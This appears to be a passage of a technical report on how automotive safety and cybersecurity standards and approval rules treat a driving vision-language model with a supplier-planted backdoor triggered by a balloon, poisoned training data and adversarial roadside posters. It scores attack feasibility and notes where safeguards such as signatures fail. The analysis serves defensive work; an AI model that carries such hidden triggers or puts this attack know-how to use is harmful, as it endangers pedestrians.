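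The argument about the camera is stronger, but it applies only to the car. Engineers can distinguish an accident from an attack, and sometimes they should. For example, they would protect the limiter's software against an attacker who wanted to replace it, even though an accident like a child carrying a balloon could not replace it.

The argument that the weakness belongs to the model works best for adversarial objects. With a backdoor, the attacker created the weakness, so a carmaker could reply that the whole event is an attack. That reply is of little practical use once the car is on the road, because the planted response is then part of the product, and the carmaker has to find or contain it however it got there.

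The broad reading is hardest to reconcile with ISO 21448, because including every attack means explaining away an unqualified exclusion in the scope clause. Koopman and Widen oppose that kind of reinterpretation. They argue that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that costs them least, and that "a standard should say what it means". They therefore want ISO and other bodies to change the definitions. They leave the relationship between safety and cybersecurity terms for further consideration, so they do not support a claim that ISO 21448 already covers attacks.

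Their warning also applies to the narrower reading suggested above. A careful carmaker can keep the model's weakness in its SOTIF analysis and send only the attacker to the cybersecurity team, but one that wants to save money can point to the words "cybersecurity threats" and omit both. An assessor could object by citing the row on AI, but the carmaker would have a reasonable answer.

### Whether the revisions move the boundary

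ISO is revising both safety standards and preparing a new series on AI. None of the published scopes mentions a trigger object, and only the AI series contains wording that might change where deliberate attacks are excluded.

The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its published scope still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, in the same words as the 2022 edition, but the text can still change at this early stage. ISO could settle the case of the adversarial pattern by adding one sentence stating that a functional insufficiency remains in scope when an attacker exploits it.

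The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Balloting began on 14 October 2026 for Part 5, on hardware, Part 10, which contains guidelines, and the part on supporting processes. A twelve-week ballot would end on 6 January 2027. The published scopes still cover malfunctioning behaviour, leave out nominal performance and do not mention attacks. They are only limited evidence about the drafts, because the scope for Part 5 still refers to the 2018 editions of other parts, and ISO may have copied it from the current edition.

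A change in the definitions could matter more than a change in the scope. If ISO defined a fault to expressly include deliberate manipulation, ISO 26262 would cover a backdoor without any new line in the scope clause. The definitions are in Part 1, and ISO closed the comment period on the second working draft of that part on 3 March 2026. The scope published with the draft is unchanged, but it does not show how the definitions are worded.

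Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, is due to be retitled from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body. The new title has no bearing on attacks, but Ward raises the related problem that engineers find it harder to define an item when a few central computers run many of a car's functions. If the driving model and the limiter run on the same computer, engineers will have to decide whether they belong to one item or two.

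Ward expected ISO to publish the third edition in the last quarter of 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release no earlier than 2027 and listed AI among the topics the new edition needs to cover.

The planned ISO 8800 series would replace the existing guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, with a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, whose scope had the same wording. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Both cover the risk of undesired safety-related behaviour "due to AI errors".

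"AI errors" could be a broader category than the three it replaces, and the scope does not exclude cybersecurity threats. If ISO defines an error by the model's output, then "accelerate" with a pedestrian ahead is an error whether the cause is a balloon, a poster or poor training data. All four cases could then fall within the series whenever the model's output was wrong, and engineers would no longer have to choose between a fault and an insufficiency to know which requirements applied. If ISO defines an error by its cause, it could again leave planted behaviour to cybersecurity engineers. The definition belongs in Part 1, which ISO has just begun to prepare.

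## How a cybersecurity threat analysis handles the same attack

A carmaker that leaves the attacker out of its safety analyses relies on ISO/SAE 21434 to cover the balloon attack. The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces, so the VLM, the camera and the limiter are all in scope. Its main procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

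### From the asset to the damage

As in the hazard analysis, engineers begin by defining the item. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) includes in this definition the item's boundary, functions and preliminary architecture, along with any security assumptions. Engineers who make the tempting assumption that the supplier delivers a model that has not been tampered with exclude one of the attacks before the analysis starts.

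Next, engineers list the assets, the things of value that an attacker could compromise. Each has at least one cybersecurity property, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the balloon attack, integrity matters most. The table shows three assets and the threat scenario for each.

| Asset | How it loses its integrity | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier trains a hidden response into the model | The model calls for acceleration when the balloon appears |
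| Training data | An outsider slips altered images into the dataset | An honest supplier trains the same response without knowing it |
| Camera input | Someone puts an adversarial object in view | An unaltered model calls for acceleration |

All three lead to the same damage scenario, in which the car accelerates into a pedestrian.

The third row is open to challenge. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe integrity as data being complete and free from unauthorised or accidental changes. A camera that films a real poster delivers an accurate image, so its data is arguably intact. An engineer who considers only tampering with the camera's signal might protect the cable and overlook the poster. Listing the driving decision as an asset avoids this problem, because the poster clearly corrupts the decision.

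Engineers then rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible. They must take the safety rating from the severity classes in Part 3 of ISO 26262, the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434. The hazard analysis gives the collision severity S3, so its safety impact is severe. A carmaker can't lower this rating on the grounds that the accident would cost it little, because ISO/SAE 21434 treats the road user as the main stakeholder (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021, *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*).

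The final steps are to identify the attack paths, rate each one's feasibility, combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide how to handle the risk. *ISO SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, a guide from the software-testing company LDRA, compares the risk value to an ASIL because both account for severity and likelihood. The comparison is loose because an ASIL does not consider how likely the failure is, while a risk value depends on how easily someone could cause it.

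### Two attack paths and their scores

ISO/SAE 21434 recommends three ways to rate attack feasibility. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, in which engineers score five factors and add up the scores. A higher total means a harder attack. The table gives the scores as reported in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025).

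| Factor | Levels and scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 week: 0; 1 month: 1; 6 months: 4; 3 years: 10; 10 years: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

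A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

On the first path, the supplier trains the model on edited images, checks that it still passes ordinary tests and delivers it to the carmaker. Someone later shows the balloon to a car. On the second path, an outsider designs a pattern by querying a copy of the model, prints it and puts it up beside the road. The scores below are example judgements for these two paths.

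| Factor | Supplier alters the weights | Outsider shows an adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (a month) | 4 (six months) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 (confidential) | 3 (restricted) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 19 | 18 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Medium |

Other engineers could defend very different totals. The supplier already has the confidential knowledge, so an engineer might score that factor 0. The total would then be 12, and feasibility would be high. If the engineers ruled out the supplier as an attacker, they would have to assess an outsider breaking into the supplier's systems instead. With a difficult window of opportunity, that path scores 28, which makes feasibility very low. The backdoor's rating therefore depends mainly on whether the carmaker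 treats its own supplier as a possible attacker.

The rating for the second path is just as sensitive. If the carmaker uses a model with published weights, the attacker needs only public knowledge and perhaps a month, which gives a total of 12 and high feasibility. If the attacker has to extract a confidential model from a car with specially made equipment, the total is 25 and feasibility is very low. Making a sign with readable words, like those Burbano and colleagues printed, is easier than either attack. The total would be only 7 for a proficient attacker with a week, an ordinary printer and restricted knowledge of the software's instructions to the model.

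The ratings also depend on the scoring table. Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce the scores from EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle security, which gives 4 points for a month and 10 for six months. With those scores, the totals for the two paths would be 22 and 24, and both ratings would fall to low.

Another method, HEAVENS, leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared it with the attack-potential method on all 256 combinations of the other four factors, estimating the elapsed time from those factors. The ratings were the same in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. HEAVENS also rates both of these paths medium. Because both methods start from the same judgements about the attacker, their agreement supports only the arithmetic.

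Feasibility also changes once the altered model is on the road. An attacker then only has to show a car the balloon, and the only difficulty is knowing which object works. If that knowledge is strictly confidential and the other four factors score 0, the total is still only 11, which means high feasibility. If engineers rated the whole attack path before delivery and never updated the rating, it would stay at medium, even though anyone who knew which object works could carry out the attack in an afternoon.

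The threat analysis doesn't rate the case of a child who happens to carry the balloon, because the cybersecurity standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions. The analysis can lead to measures that protect her, but her case gives the cybersecurity team no reason to treat the risk as more urgent.

### An attack that never touches the car

In both paths, the person on the street needs no physical or electronic access to the car. This makes the window of opportunity difficult to rate, since the factor combines the type of access with how long it lasts. Ansys' *Risk Graph* describes the "unlimited" level as high availability through a public or untrusted network with no time limit. A pavement fits part of this description because it is public and available all day, but it is not a network.

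Lautenbach and colleagues report that practitioners found the window of opportunity particularly unclear as a factor, and they adopt a proposal to split it into the means of access and the exposure time. To use the poster, an attacker needs access to a place within about 25 metres of the car's path. An attacker who doesn't care which car responds can leave the poster up for weeks, so a rating of "easy" or "unlimited" seems more accurate than "difficult", even though any one car is exposed for only a few seconds.

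The other two recommended methods could underrate the attack. In the attack-vector method, feasibility rises with the attacker's distance from the item, so an attack over the internet rates higher than one that requires physical access. The third method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is widely used in IT security. Engineers calculate exploitability as

> 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

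Each factor is a number below 1. The attack vector has its lowest value, 0.2, for a physical attack, so classifying the poster as physical would give it about a quarter of the exploitability of an otherwise identical remote attack.

That reduction makes sense for an attacker who has to open up each car. Someone with a poster has to be physically present only once, and every car that passes is then exposed. Lautenbach and colleagues also suggest screening threats early by access alone, provisionally rating physical attacks low and remote attacks high. A team that uses this shortcut should make an exception for attacks through the camera, or it might rank the poster among its lowest priorities.

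### Whether the model's weakness is a vulnerability

ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. Neither definition requires a break-in or a programming error, so the poster may exploit a vulnerability even if the camera, the network and the software all work correctly.

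An unaltered model that calls for acceleration when it sees a printed pattern has a weakness, because this characteristic leads to undesirable behaviour. If someone can design the pattern and put it up, the weakness is also a vulnerability. Röttgermann and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers need a vulnerability analysis to decide whether a weakness is a vulnerability. The cybersecurity team therefore can't dismiss the pattern by definition without first looking for an attack path.

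This reading counts an influence on a car's behaviour as a vulnerability only if the resulting behaviour is undesirable, which answers the objection that it would count every influence. A pedestrian can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and some people do this to annoy the passengers. But the car is supposed to stop for people, so its braking is not undesirable in the relevant sense. Accelerating towards someone because of a poster is clearly undesirable. The definition leaves some cases doubtful, such as a car that brakes for a stop sign on a shirt, but the balloon and the bus-shelter poster aren't among them.

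A European standard supports the broader reading of "vulnerability". CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, which covers cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, lists attacks through poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples under "AI-specific vulnerabilities". The standard is still a draft and was not written to interpret ISO/SAE 21434, but it weakens the argument that cybersecurity engineers use "vulnerability" only for flaws in software and networks.

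With a backdoor, the case is easier. The altered weights are a defect, and the attacker planted them to be exploited.

### Choosing a treatment

Companies can use their own matrix or formula to turn impact and feasibility into a risk value. Suppose the carmaker's matrix gives a severe impact a risk value of 5 for high feasibility, 4 for medium, 3 for low and 2 for very low. Both attack paths then have a risk value of 4. With the other scores discussed above, either path could have any value from 2 to 5.

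The carmaker can avoid the risk, for example by not letting the VLM control the car's speed, or it can reduce, share or accept the risk. According to Lautenbach and colleagues, engineers must write cybersecurity goals, which are high-level requirements, if they decide to reduce a risk, and a cybersecurity claim if they accept or share it.

If the engineers accept the risk from the poster because an attacker would have to extract the model from a car, their claim should state that reason. This is because the reason no longer holds if the supplier publishes the weights or another company sells the same model.

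The usual security measures are less effective at reducing the risk of these attacks. A digital signature doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who would sign the altered weights. Authentication can block false messages on the car's internal network, but a poster reaches the model through the camera. A useful goal against the backdoor would be for the carmaker to install only weights whose training it can check or repeat. A useful goal against both attacks would be to ensure that no object in view can make the car accelerate towards a person. The independent limiter would meet that second goal, so the cybersecurity team may ask for the same device as the safety team.

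### A joint analysis of hazards and threats

The two analyses share an item and a severity scale, so engineers could do them together. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a workflow in which engineers define the item once, identify hazards and threats side by side, rate them with a HARA and a TARA, and finish with safety goals and decisions on how to treat the threats.

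The item under analysis is a camera-based perception module in a car at Level 3 or above, which passes a list of objects or a labelled image to a separate planner. The analysis examines five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The entries on robustness are the closest to the running example.

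In the HARA, Pavlitska and colleagues assign an ASIL to misclassification caused by crafted adversarial input. They rate controllability C3 because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. The TARA lists three related threats, all rated high risk.

| Threat | Feasibility and reason given | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted object placed in the scene | Medium: physical access | Robust training and detection |
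| Manipulated images uploaded into the training data | High: easy injection | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
| A sticker that makes the model see a vehicle as empty road | Medium: physical proximity needed | Physical robustness and adversarial training |

The workflow has both teams consider adversarial input, so neither can exclude it on the grounds that the other's standard covers it. It also reveals links that separate analyses might miss. For example, a model's failure to generalise is a safety problem in rare conditions, and an attacker can also exploit it.

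The ratings are mostly asserted. Each feasibility rating has a reason only a few words long, and the tables contain no scores for time, expertise or equipment. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement rather than on incident data or a panel of experts. The medium rating for the crafted object agrees with the total of 18 above, which also rests on judgement.

"Easy injection" is the weakest of these reasons. If a developer collects images from a website where anyone can upload them, an attack by an expert with a month, public knowledge and specialised equipment would score 12, or high feasibility. If the developer records all its data with its own test cars, the attacker has to break into a private system and learn confidential details, which raises the score to 28, or very low feasibility. Shuai and colleagues controlled the dataset they poisoned, so their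 result is evidence about the effect of poisoning but not about how easily an outsider could do it.

The analysis also omits a supplier who alters the weights directly. Pavlitska and colleagues list the model update and training pipeline as an asset, then exclude it because limitations of neural networks don't directly affect it. They still treat poisoned data as a threat to the model's behaviour, but monitoring a dataset would not reveal that a supplier had trained the model on a different one.

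### Whether an attack can have an ASIL

Assigning an ASIL to a crafted input is consistent with ISO 26262 if the ASIL rates the car's behaviour. The row for that input would then have the same ASIL as any other row that ends in the same collision.

An ASIL, the risk rating in ISO 26262, is poorly suited to rating the attack itself. Its exposure class would have to reflect how often attackers strike rather than how often the vehicle is in the relevant driving situation. An unaltered model's weakness to a visual pattern also seems to be a matter of nominal performance, which ISO 26262 does not cover.

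The safety goal that Pavlitska and colleagues attach to the row requires perception models to be robust against adversarial manipulation. An engineer developing that robustness to ASIL D would have no accepted way to show that it was sufficient, since an attacker can always try another pattern. A goal about the car's acceleration, like the one derived from the hazard analysis, avoids this problem. It is clearer to give the acceleration an ASIL and the attack a risk value, and to cross-reference the two entries.

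### What three other documents add

Some newer documents draw the boundary between safety and security differently. The most inclusive is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), from the American standards organisation UL. Companies that follow it build a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle without human supervision is acceptably safe. The standard includes a general requirement for a security plan and some points specific to autonomous vehicles, but otherwise leaves out the details of information security. It explicitly includes physical attacks and gives damage to a sensor as the example.

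UL 4600's scope also covers misleading sensor data, incorrect or biased training data, and human contributions to risk, including "accidental and malicious physical acts" by pedestrians and others. Holding up a balloon or a poster to make a car accelerate seems to be a malicious physical act, and a child with the same balloon would be an accidental case. A carmaker would therefore find it much harder to leave either out of its safety argument under UL 4600 than under ISO 21448. How the supplier's tampering fits is less clear, because altering weights is not a physical act. The safety argument could cover it under training data or leave it to the security plan.

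UL requires the company to consider all these situations and argue that the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't require the vehicle to keep operating normally in all of them. A company may exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but it must argue that the exclusion is safe. If it excludes snow, for example, it has to explain what the car does when snow falls unexpectedly. A carmaker that excluded streets with adversarial posters would likewise have to explain how the car would recognise one.

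ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems across industries. Its section on malicious inputs distinguishes inputs that break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, from inputs that make a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. ISO/IEC point to existing IT security standards for the first kind, but consider existing standards and best practices insufficient for the second. The poster is of the second kind, and so is the balloon once the model has a backdoor.

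A note in the same section limits the report to achieving functional safety "even in the presence of an AI-specific security threat". The report does not cover how to control the malicious action itself. This division of work is close to the one suggested earlier for ISO 21448, but here it is explicit in the document itself.

ISO/IEC also propose deciding whether protection is needed by comparing the possible attackers with the possible victims. If only the attackers could get hurt, a developer may sometimes leave out the protection. This exception doesn't apply to the balloon attack because the victim is a pedestrian who may know nothing about it.

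The countermeasures in TR 5469 are better suited to the poster than to the backdoor. One is adversarial training, in which developers show the model misleading examples together with the correct answers. Others try to remove the misleading pattern from the image, though ISO/IEC note that two well-known methods of this kind have failed in some scenarios. Neither approach would reliably remove a backdoor triggered by an ordinary balloon. The report covers poisoned data in one short paragraph of this section and later recommends checking that training and test data are free of malicious changes. It is sensible to check the test data too, because an attacker who could alter both sets could also hide the effect. But a technical report gives guidance, not requirements, so a carmaker can ignore these recommendations and still comply with ISO 26262.

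The third document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers Level 3 and 4 automated driving and "outlines cybersecurity considerations". It has a section on safety-related cybersecurity monitoring and an annex on AI. In *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, the cybersecurity company PlaxidityX describes stricter requirements, saying that manufacturers must include TARA results when they define acceptable risk and must apply ISO/SAE 21434.

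The first point, if accurate, would be a real advance because the risk from the balloon attack would count towards deciding whether the driverless car is safe enough. The second is doubtful because ISO states that the document has no normative references, meaning it makes no other standard part of its requirements. PlaxidityX also sells products and services for this kind of work. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

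UL 4600 excludes the question of whether a human supervisor is effective, and ISO/TS 5083 starts at Level 3. For a Level 2 car, which a human supervises, the carmaker therefore has to connect its safety and cybersecurity analyses without much help from either standard.

### When each team relies on the other

Competent safety and cybersecurity teams can leave the pedestrian with less protection than either intended if each relies on the other's work. Suppose the safety team divides the ASIL D requirement equally between the VLM and the limiter, assuming that the cybersecurity team will keep tampered models out of the car. The cybersecurity team sees the limiter in the architecture and concludes that the car can't hit anyone. The team therefore lowers the impact rating from severe to negligible, which reduces the risk value from 4 to 1. It then accepts the risk and doesn't investigate the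 supplier.

The pedestrian then depends on an ASIL B limiter, and nobody has studied whether an attacker could disable it too, because the limiter was the reason for closing the case. Each team's documents might look reasonable to an assessor who didn't read the other team's.

The hazard analysis avoids this kind of circular reasoning by ignoring safeguards inside the item. A cybersecurity team can do the same by first rating the damage as if the limiter did not exist. It can count the limiter as a safeguard later, after analysing attacks on the limiter itself.

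The teams can also miss the problem after the car is on sale. The safety team may receive a report of one unexplained acceleration near a fairground, while the cybersecurity team reads a new paper about models that respond to balloons. Together, these would be a good reason to test the model with a balloon right away, even though neither proves much alone.

Safety and security engineers expect different causes of failure. *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025) describes cybersecurity as protection against intentional manipulation and safety as mainly protection against random faults. Many security specialists share this view, but ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults, and a planted response can be one. A security engineer who thinks safety work is about worn parts and broken wires may not realise that the safety team needs to hear about a suspicious supplier.

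### What the handover has to contain

In a useful handover, the safety and cybersecurity teams each pass information to the other and define the item the same way. If the safety team's item includes the limiter but the cybersecurity team's stops at the VLM, they may each assume that the other has analysed the connection between the VLM and the limiter. The table lists what the shared record should contain for the driverless car.

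| Information | Entry for the balloon case | What the receiving team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour and its rating | Acceleration towards a person: S3, ASIL D | Cybersecurity uses it as a damage scenario with severe impact |
| Safeguards that the safety goal depends on | The limiter, its radar and its update channel | Cybersecurity adds them to its list of assets |
| Time limit | Full braking within 1.1 seconds | Cybersecurity checks that its own measures don't delay the brakes |
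| Attacks that could defeat several safeguards | The VLM and the limiter's network come from the same public model | Safety reconsiders how it divided the ASIL |
| Accepted risks and the reasons | The poster, because an attacker would need the confidential model | Safety decides whether the car must withstand it anyway |
| Accidental versions of the attack | A child carries the balloon past the car | Safety keeps the case in its SOTIF analysis |
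| Events that reopen the case | New or published weights, an unexplained acceleration, a newly published attack | Both teams repeat the affected parts of their analyses |

The record also needs a rule that a case stays with the team that found it until a named person on the other team accepts it in writing, with a deadline for their answer. Without that rule, a case can be marked "passed to cybersecurity" when someone has emailed it but nobody has accepted it.

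The supplier also has to take part. ISO/SAE 21434 has a clause on dividing cybersecurity responsibilities between customer and supplier, but Lautenbach observes that each company in the supply chain may see only part of the system, and that intellectual property concerns can keep them from sharing information. A VLM supplier may not know that its model will control speed near pedestrians, and the carmaker may not know which public model the supplier started from. The carmaker should ask for the name of that public model in the contract, because both teams need it for the dependent-failure analysis and the feasibility rating. It should also check the answer where it can, since a dishonest supplier is one of the attackers in the TARA.

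The entry on reopening a case is likely to matter more for a VLM than for most car parts, because a supplier may retrain a driving model every few months, while a brake controller may keep the same software for years. Each new set of weights could contain a backdoor that the last one did not. ISO/SAE 21434 is not explicit about how engineers should update a finished TARA, so the carmaker has to set its own rule. For example, it could keep new weights out of cars until both teams have reviewed the change.

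## What approval authorities require about attacks

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 bind a carmaker only if a law or a contract requires them. But where type approval applies, the carmaker has to satisfy a public authority before it can sell the car, and that authority has to consider attacks. It does so mainly under the cybersecurity regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The regulation covers every car with at least one electronic control unit, so both versions of the running example need this approval.

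### A certificate for the company and an approval for the car

The carmaker must first show the authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding, rating and treating risks, testing vehicles, and watching for attacks until the last car of the type is off the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years and covers these processes but not the driving model. The authority then assesses each vehicle type separately. For example, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), by Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili), gives assessors one workflow for the certificate and another for the vehicle.

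The carmaker must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for the vehicle type. It must consider every threat listed in Annex 5 of the regulation and "any other relevant risk", protect the vehicle with proportionate measures, and test those measures. The authority checks the documents and then tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated high. If the carmaker's threat analysis rates a backdoor planted by its supplier as very hard to carry out, the authority is therefore less likely to test the protection against it.

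Authorities must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete, if the carmaker has left an identified risk untreated, or if they don't receive enough information to judge.

The supplier duties matter most for the backdoor. The carmaker must identify and manage supplier-related risks for the vehicle type, and the authority must verify that the carmaker has collected and checked the necessary information through the supply chain. A carmaker that could not name the public model behind its VLM would have trouble showing this. UNECE does not define how much checking is enough, so one authority might accept a signed statement from the supplier while another might ask for training records. Authorities have to share their methods in a UN database and can comment on each other's, which should reduce these differences over time.

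The three ISO standards appear only in a footnote, as examples of what assessors should know. The footnote still refers to ISO/PAS 21448, the withdrawn predecessor of the SOTIF standard. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, advises in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. A threat analysis under that standard is therefore a natural way to prepare for approval, though carmakers may use another method.

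### Does the threat list include a balloon or a poster?

Annex 5 lists dozens of threats, vulnerabilities and methods of attack, but none mentions a camera, machine learning or training data. The table shows the closest entries.

| Entry in Annex 5 | Fit with the running example | Listed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 27.1: hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good for a backdoor planted by the supplier | Follow best practices in development |
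| 12.3: software manipulated before an otherwise intact update | Good for new weights that someone altered before release | Use secure update procedures |
| 28.1: software bugs | Loose for an unaltered model's weakness | Follow best practices; test with adequate coverage |
| 6.1: information from an untrusted source | Loose for a poster, since the entry concerns communication channels | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
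| 16.3: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Loose for a poster, since the entry concerns external connections | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| 32.1: manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Closest for a poster, but the entry concerns physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Entry 27.1 fits the backdoor well, because the supplier has engineered the weights to enable an attack. A carmaker's assessment therefore has to cover malicious suppliers, which a threat analysis could leave out by assuming that suppliers are honest. But the countermeasure is so general that a carmaker could claim to have followed it without inspecting the training data.

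The poster is harder to classify. UNECE's example for entry 32.1 is a magnet that falsifies the reading of a gearbox sensor. Like the magnet, a poster changes what the car senses without breaking into its electronics, but the camera captures the poster accurately, and nobody has to attach it to the vehicle. Preventing unauthorised access would also do nothing to stop someone who never touches the car.

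The regulation defines a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. The definition doesn't mention intent or a break-in, so a poster that makes a car accelerate at pedestrians seems to be a relevant risk even though the regulation doesn't list it. If a listed countermeasure is insufficient, the carmaker must find another. For attacks on sensor data, the annex suggests comparing several sources of information, which is roughly what a radar-based limiter does.

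An assessor could therefore object if a carmaker with a camera-based VLM had ignored posters, but one who checked only the items on the list would not notice the omission.

Amendments have not closed this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, describes a supplement that improved the explanations of spoofing threats. The current examples are satellite positioning signals and radio messages between vehicles. Regulation 155 is not among the many UN regulations that Council of the EU documents list for amendment in June 2026. A May 2026 proposal, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, deals with ordinary equipment that draws power from the vehicle.

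### The German audit study

In 2023, researchers from the German car-parts supplier ZF, the Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik assessed how existing rules apply to AI. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues concluded that Regulation 155 and ISO 26262 do not cover aspects specific to AI. They proposed 50 requirements that do, and tried three of them on a neural network that recognises traffic signs.

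The first of the three requires the system's performance to stay within an allowed worst-case error, whether the worst case comes from bad weather or an adversarial attack. An auditor would therefore apply the same limit to both without having to decide whether anyone meant harm. The second requires the training, test and evaluation datasets to be independent of each other, and the third requires an explanation of the model's decisions. The group marked all three as highly recommended at every ASIL from A to D.

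The worst-case test could expose a weakness to posters if the auditor searched for misleading patterns. None of the three checks would reliably reveal the balloon trigger, because independent test data and explanations help only if the test images include a balloon.

The study's conclusion about Regulation 155 is still correct for the regulation's list of threats, but the duty to consider other relevant risks covers AI without naming it. Most of the changes since the study have been outside the regulation. ISO and ISO/IEC have published their guidance on AI, including ISO/PAS 8800, but carmakers can obtain approval under Regulation 155 without following any of it.

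### EU rules for a car without a driver

Driverless cars need a further approval in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. A robotaxi confined to one part of a city fits the first category. Under this scheme, carmakers can generally register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

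The definition of functional safety closely follows ISO 26262, but malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour of "a component or a system", where ISO 26262 refers to the item. An assessor can therefore treat the backdoored model's wrong answer as a malfunction before the car has moved.

The approval rules use the term "operational safety" for what ISO calls SOTIF. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, from disturbances such as fog or shadows, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users. Unlike the scope of ISO 21448, this definition does not exclude cybersecurity threats.

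The carmaker's safety analysis must cover a list of subjects that explicitly includes attacks. One item includes "intentional tampering" with the driving system. The phrase follows a reference to misuse and mistakes by occupants and operators, so the drafters may have had in mind people who interfere with a finished car, but the wording is broad enough to cover a supplier who alters the model's weights. Another item covers cybersecurity threats to the system's safety and leaves their analysis to Regulation 155. A carmaker can therefore answer that item by pointing to its cybersecurity file, which may not cover posters used as triggers.

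A third item fits the poster better because it does not depend on an attacker. It requires the analysis to cover situations in which the car becomes dangerous because it misinterprets its environment, such as when a model takes a bus-shelter advertisement for an instruction to accelerate.

The separate cybersecurity requirement is narrower. The driving system must be protected from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation 155, but that phrase covers neither the poster nor a supplier training its own model.

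The performance rules protect the pedestrian more directly. In town, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, whatever manoeuvre the car is performing. The rules make no exception for what the pedestrian carries. When a pedestrian steps into the lane of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car must generally avoid a collision if it would otherwise take more than 0.94 seconds to reach them. The pedestrian in the running example is 2.4 seconds away at constant speed, so a car that accelerates into them clearly fails the requirement.

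The carmaker must also show that the car is no riskier than a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. European Commission guidance suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 400 hours a year, could cause four deaths a year and still meet that limit. The comparison by scenario is stricter about a known danger to people with balloons, but it has no effect if nobody has identified it.

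### The running example in an approval

Suppose a carmaker applies to an EU authority for approval to run the driverless car as a taxi in one part of a city. The car's VLM contains the balloon backdoor, but the carmaker doesn't know about it.

The authority begins with two company certificates, one for cybersecurity management and one for safety management. To get the safety certificate, the carmaker must show that its safety and cybersecurity departments have effective communication channels and that its suppliers have suitable safety processes. The carmaker can show all of this without discussing the driving model.

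The risk assessment under Regulation 155 is the first point at which a carmaker must address anything like a backdoor. Entry 27.1 in the regulation's list of threats covers software engineered to enable an attack, so the assessor has to check that the carmaker considered that threat. The carmaker might reply that it audited the supplier's development process. The regulation does not require the assessor to ask what could activate hidden behaviour or whether anyone has searched for it.

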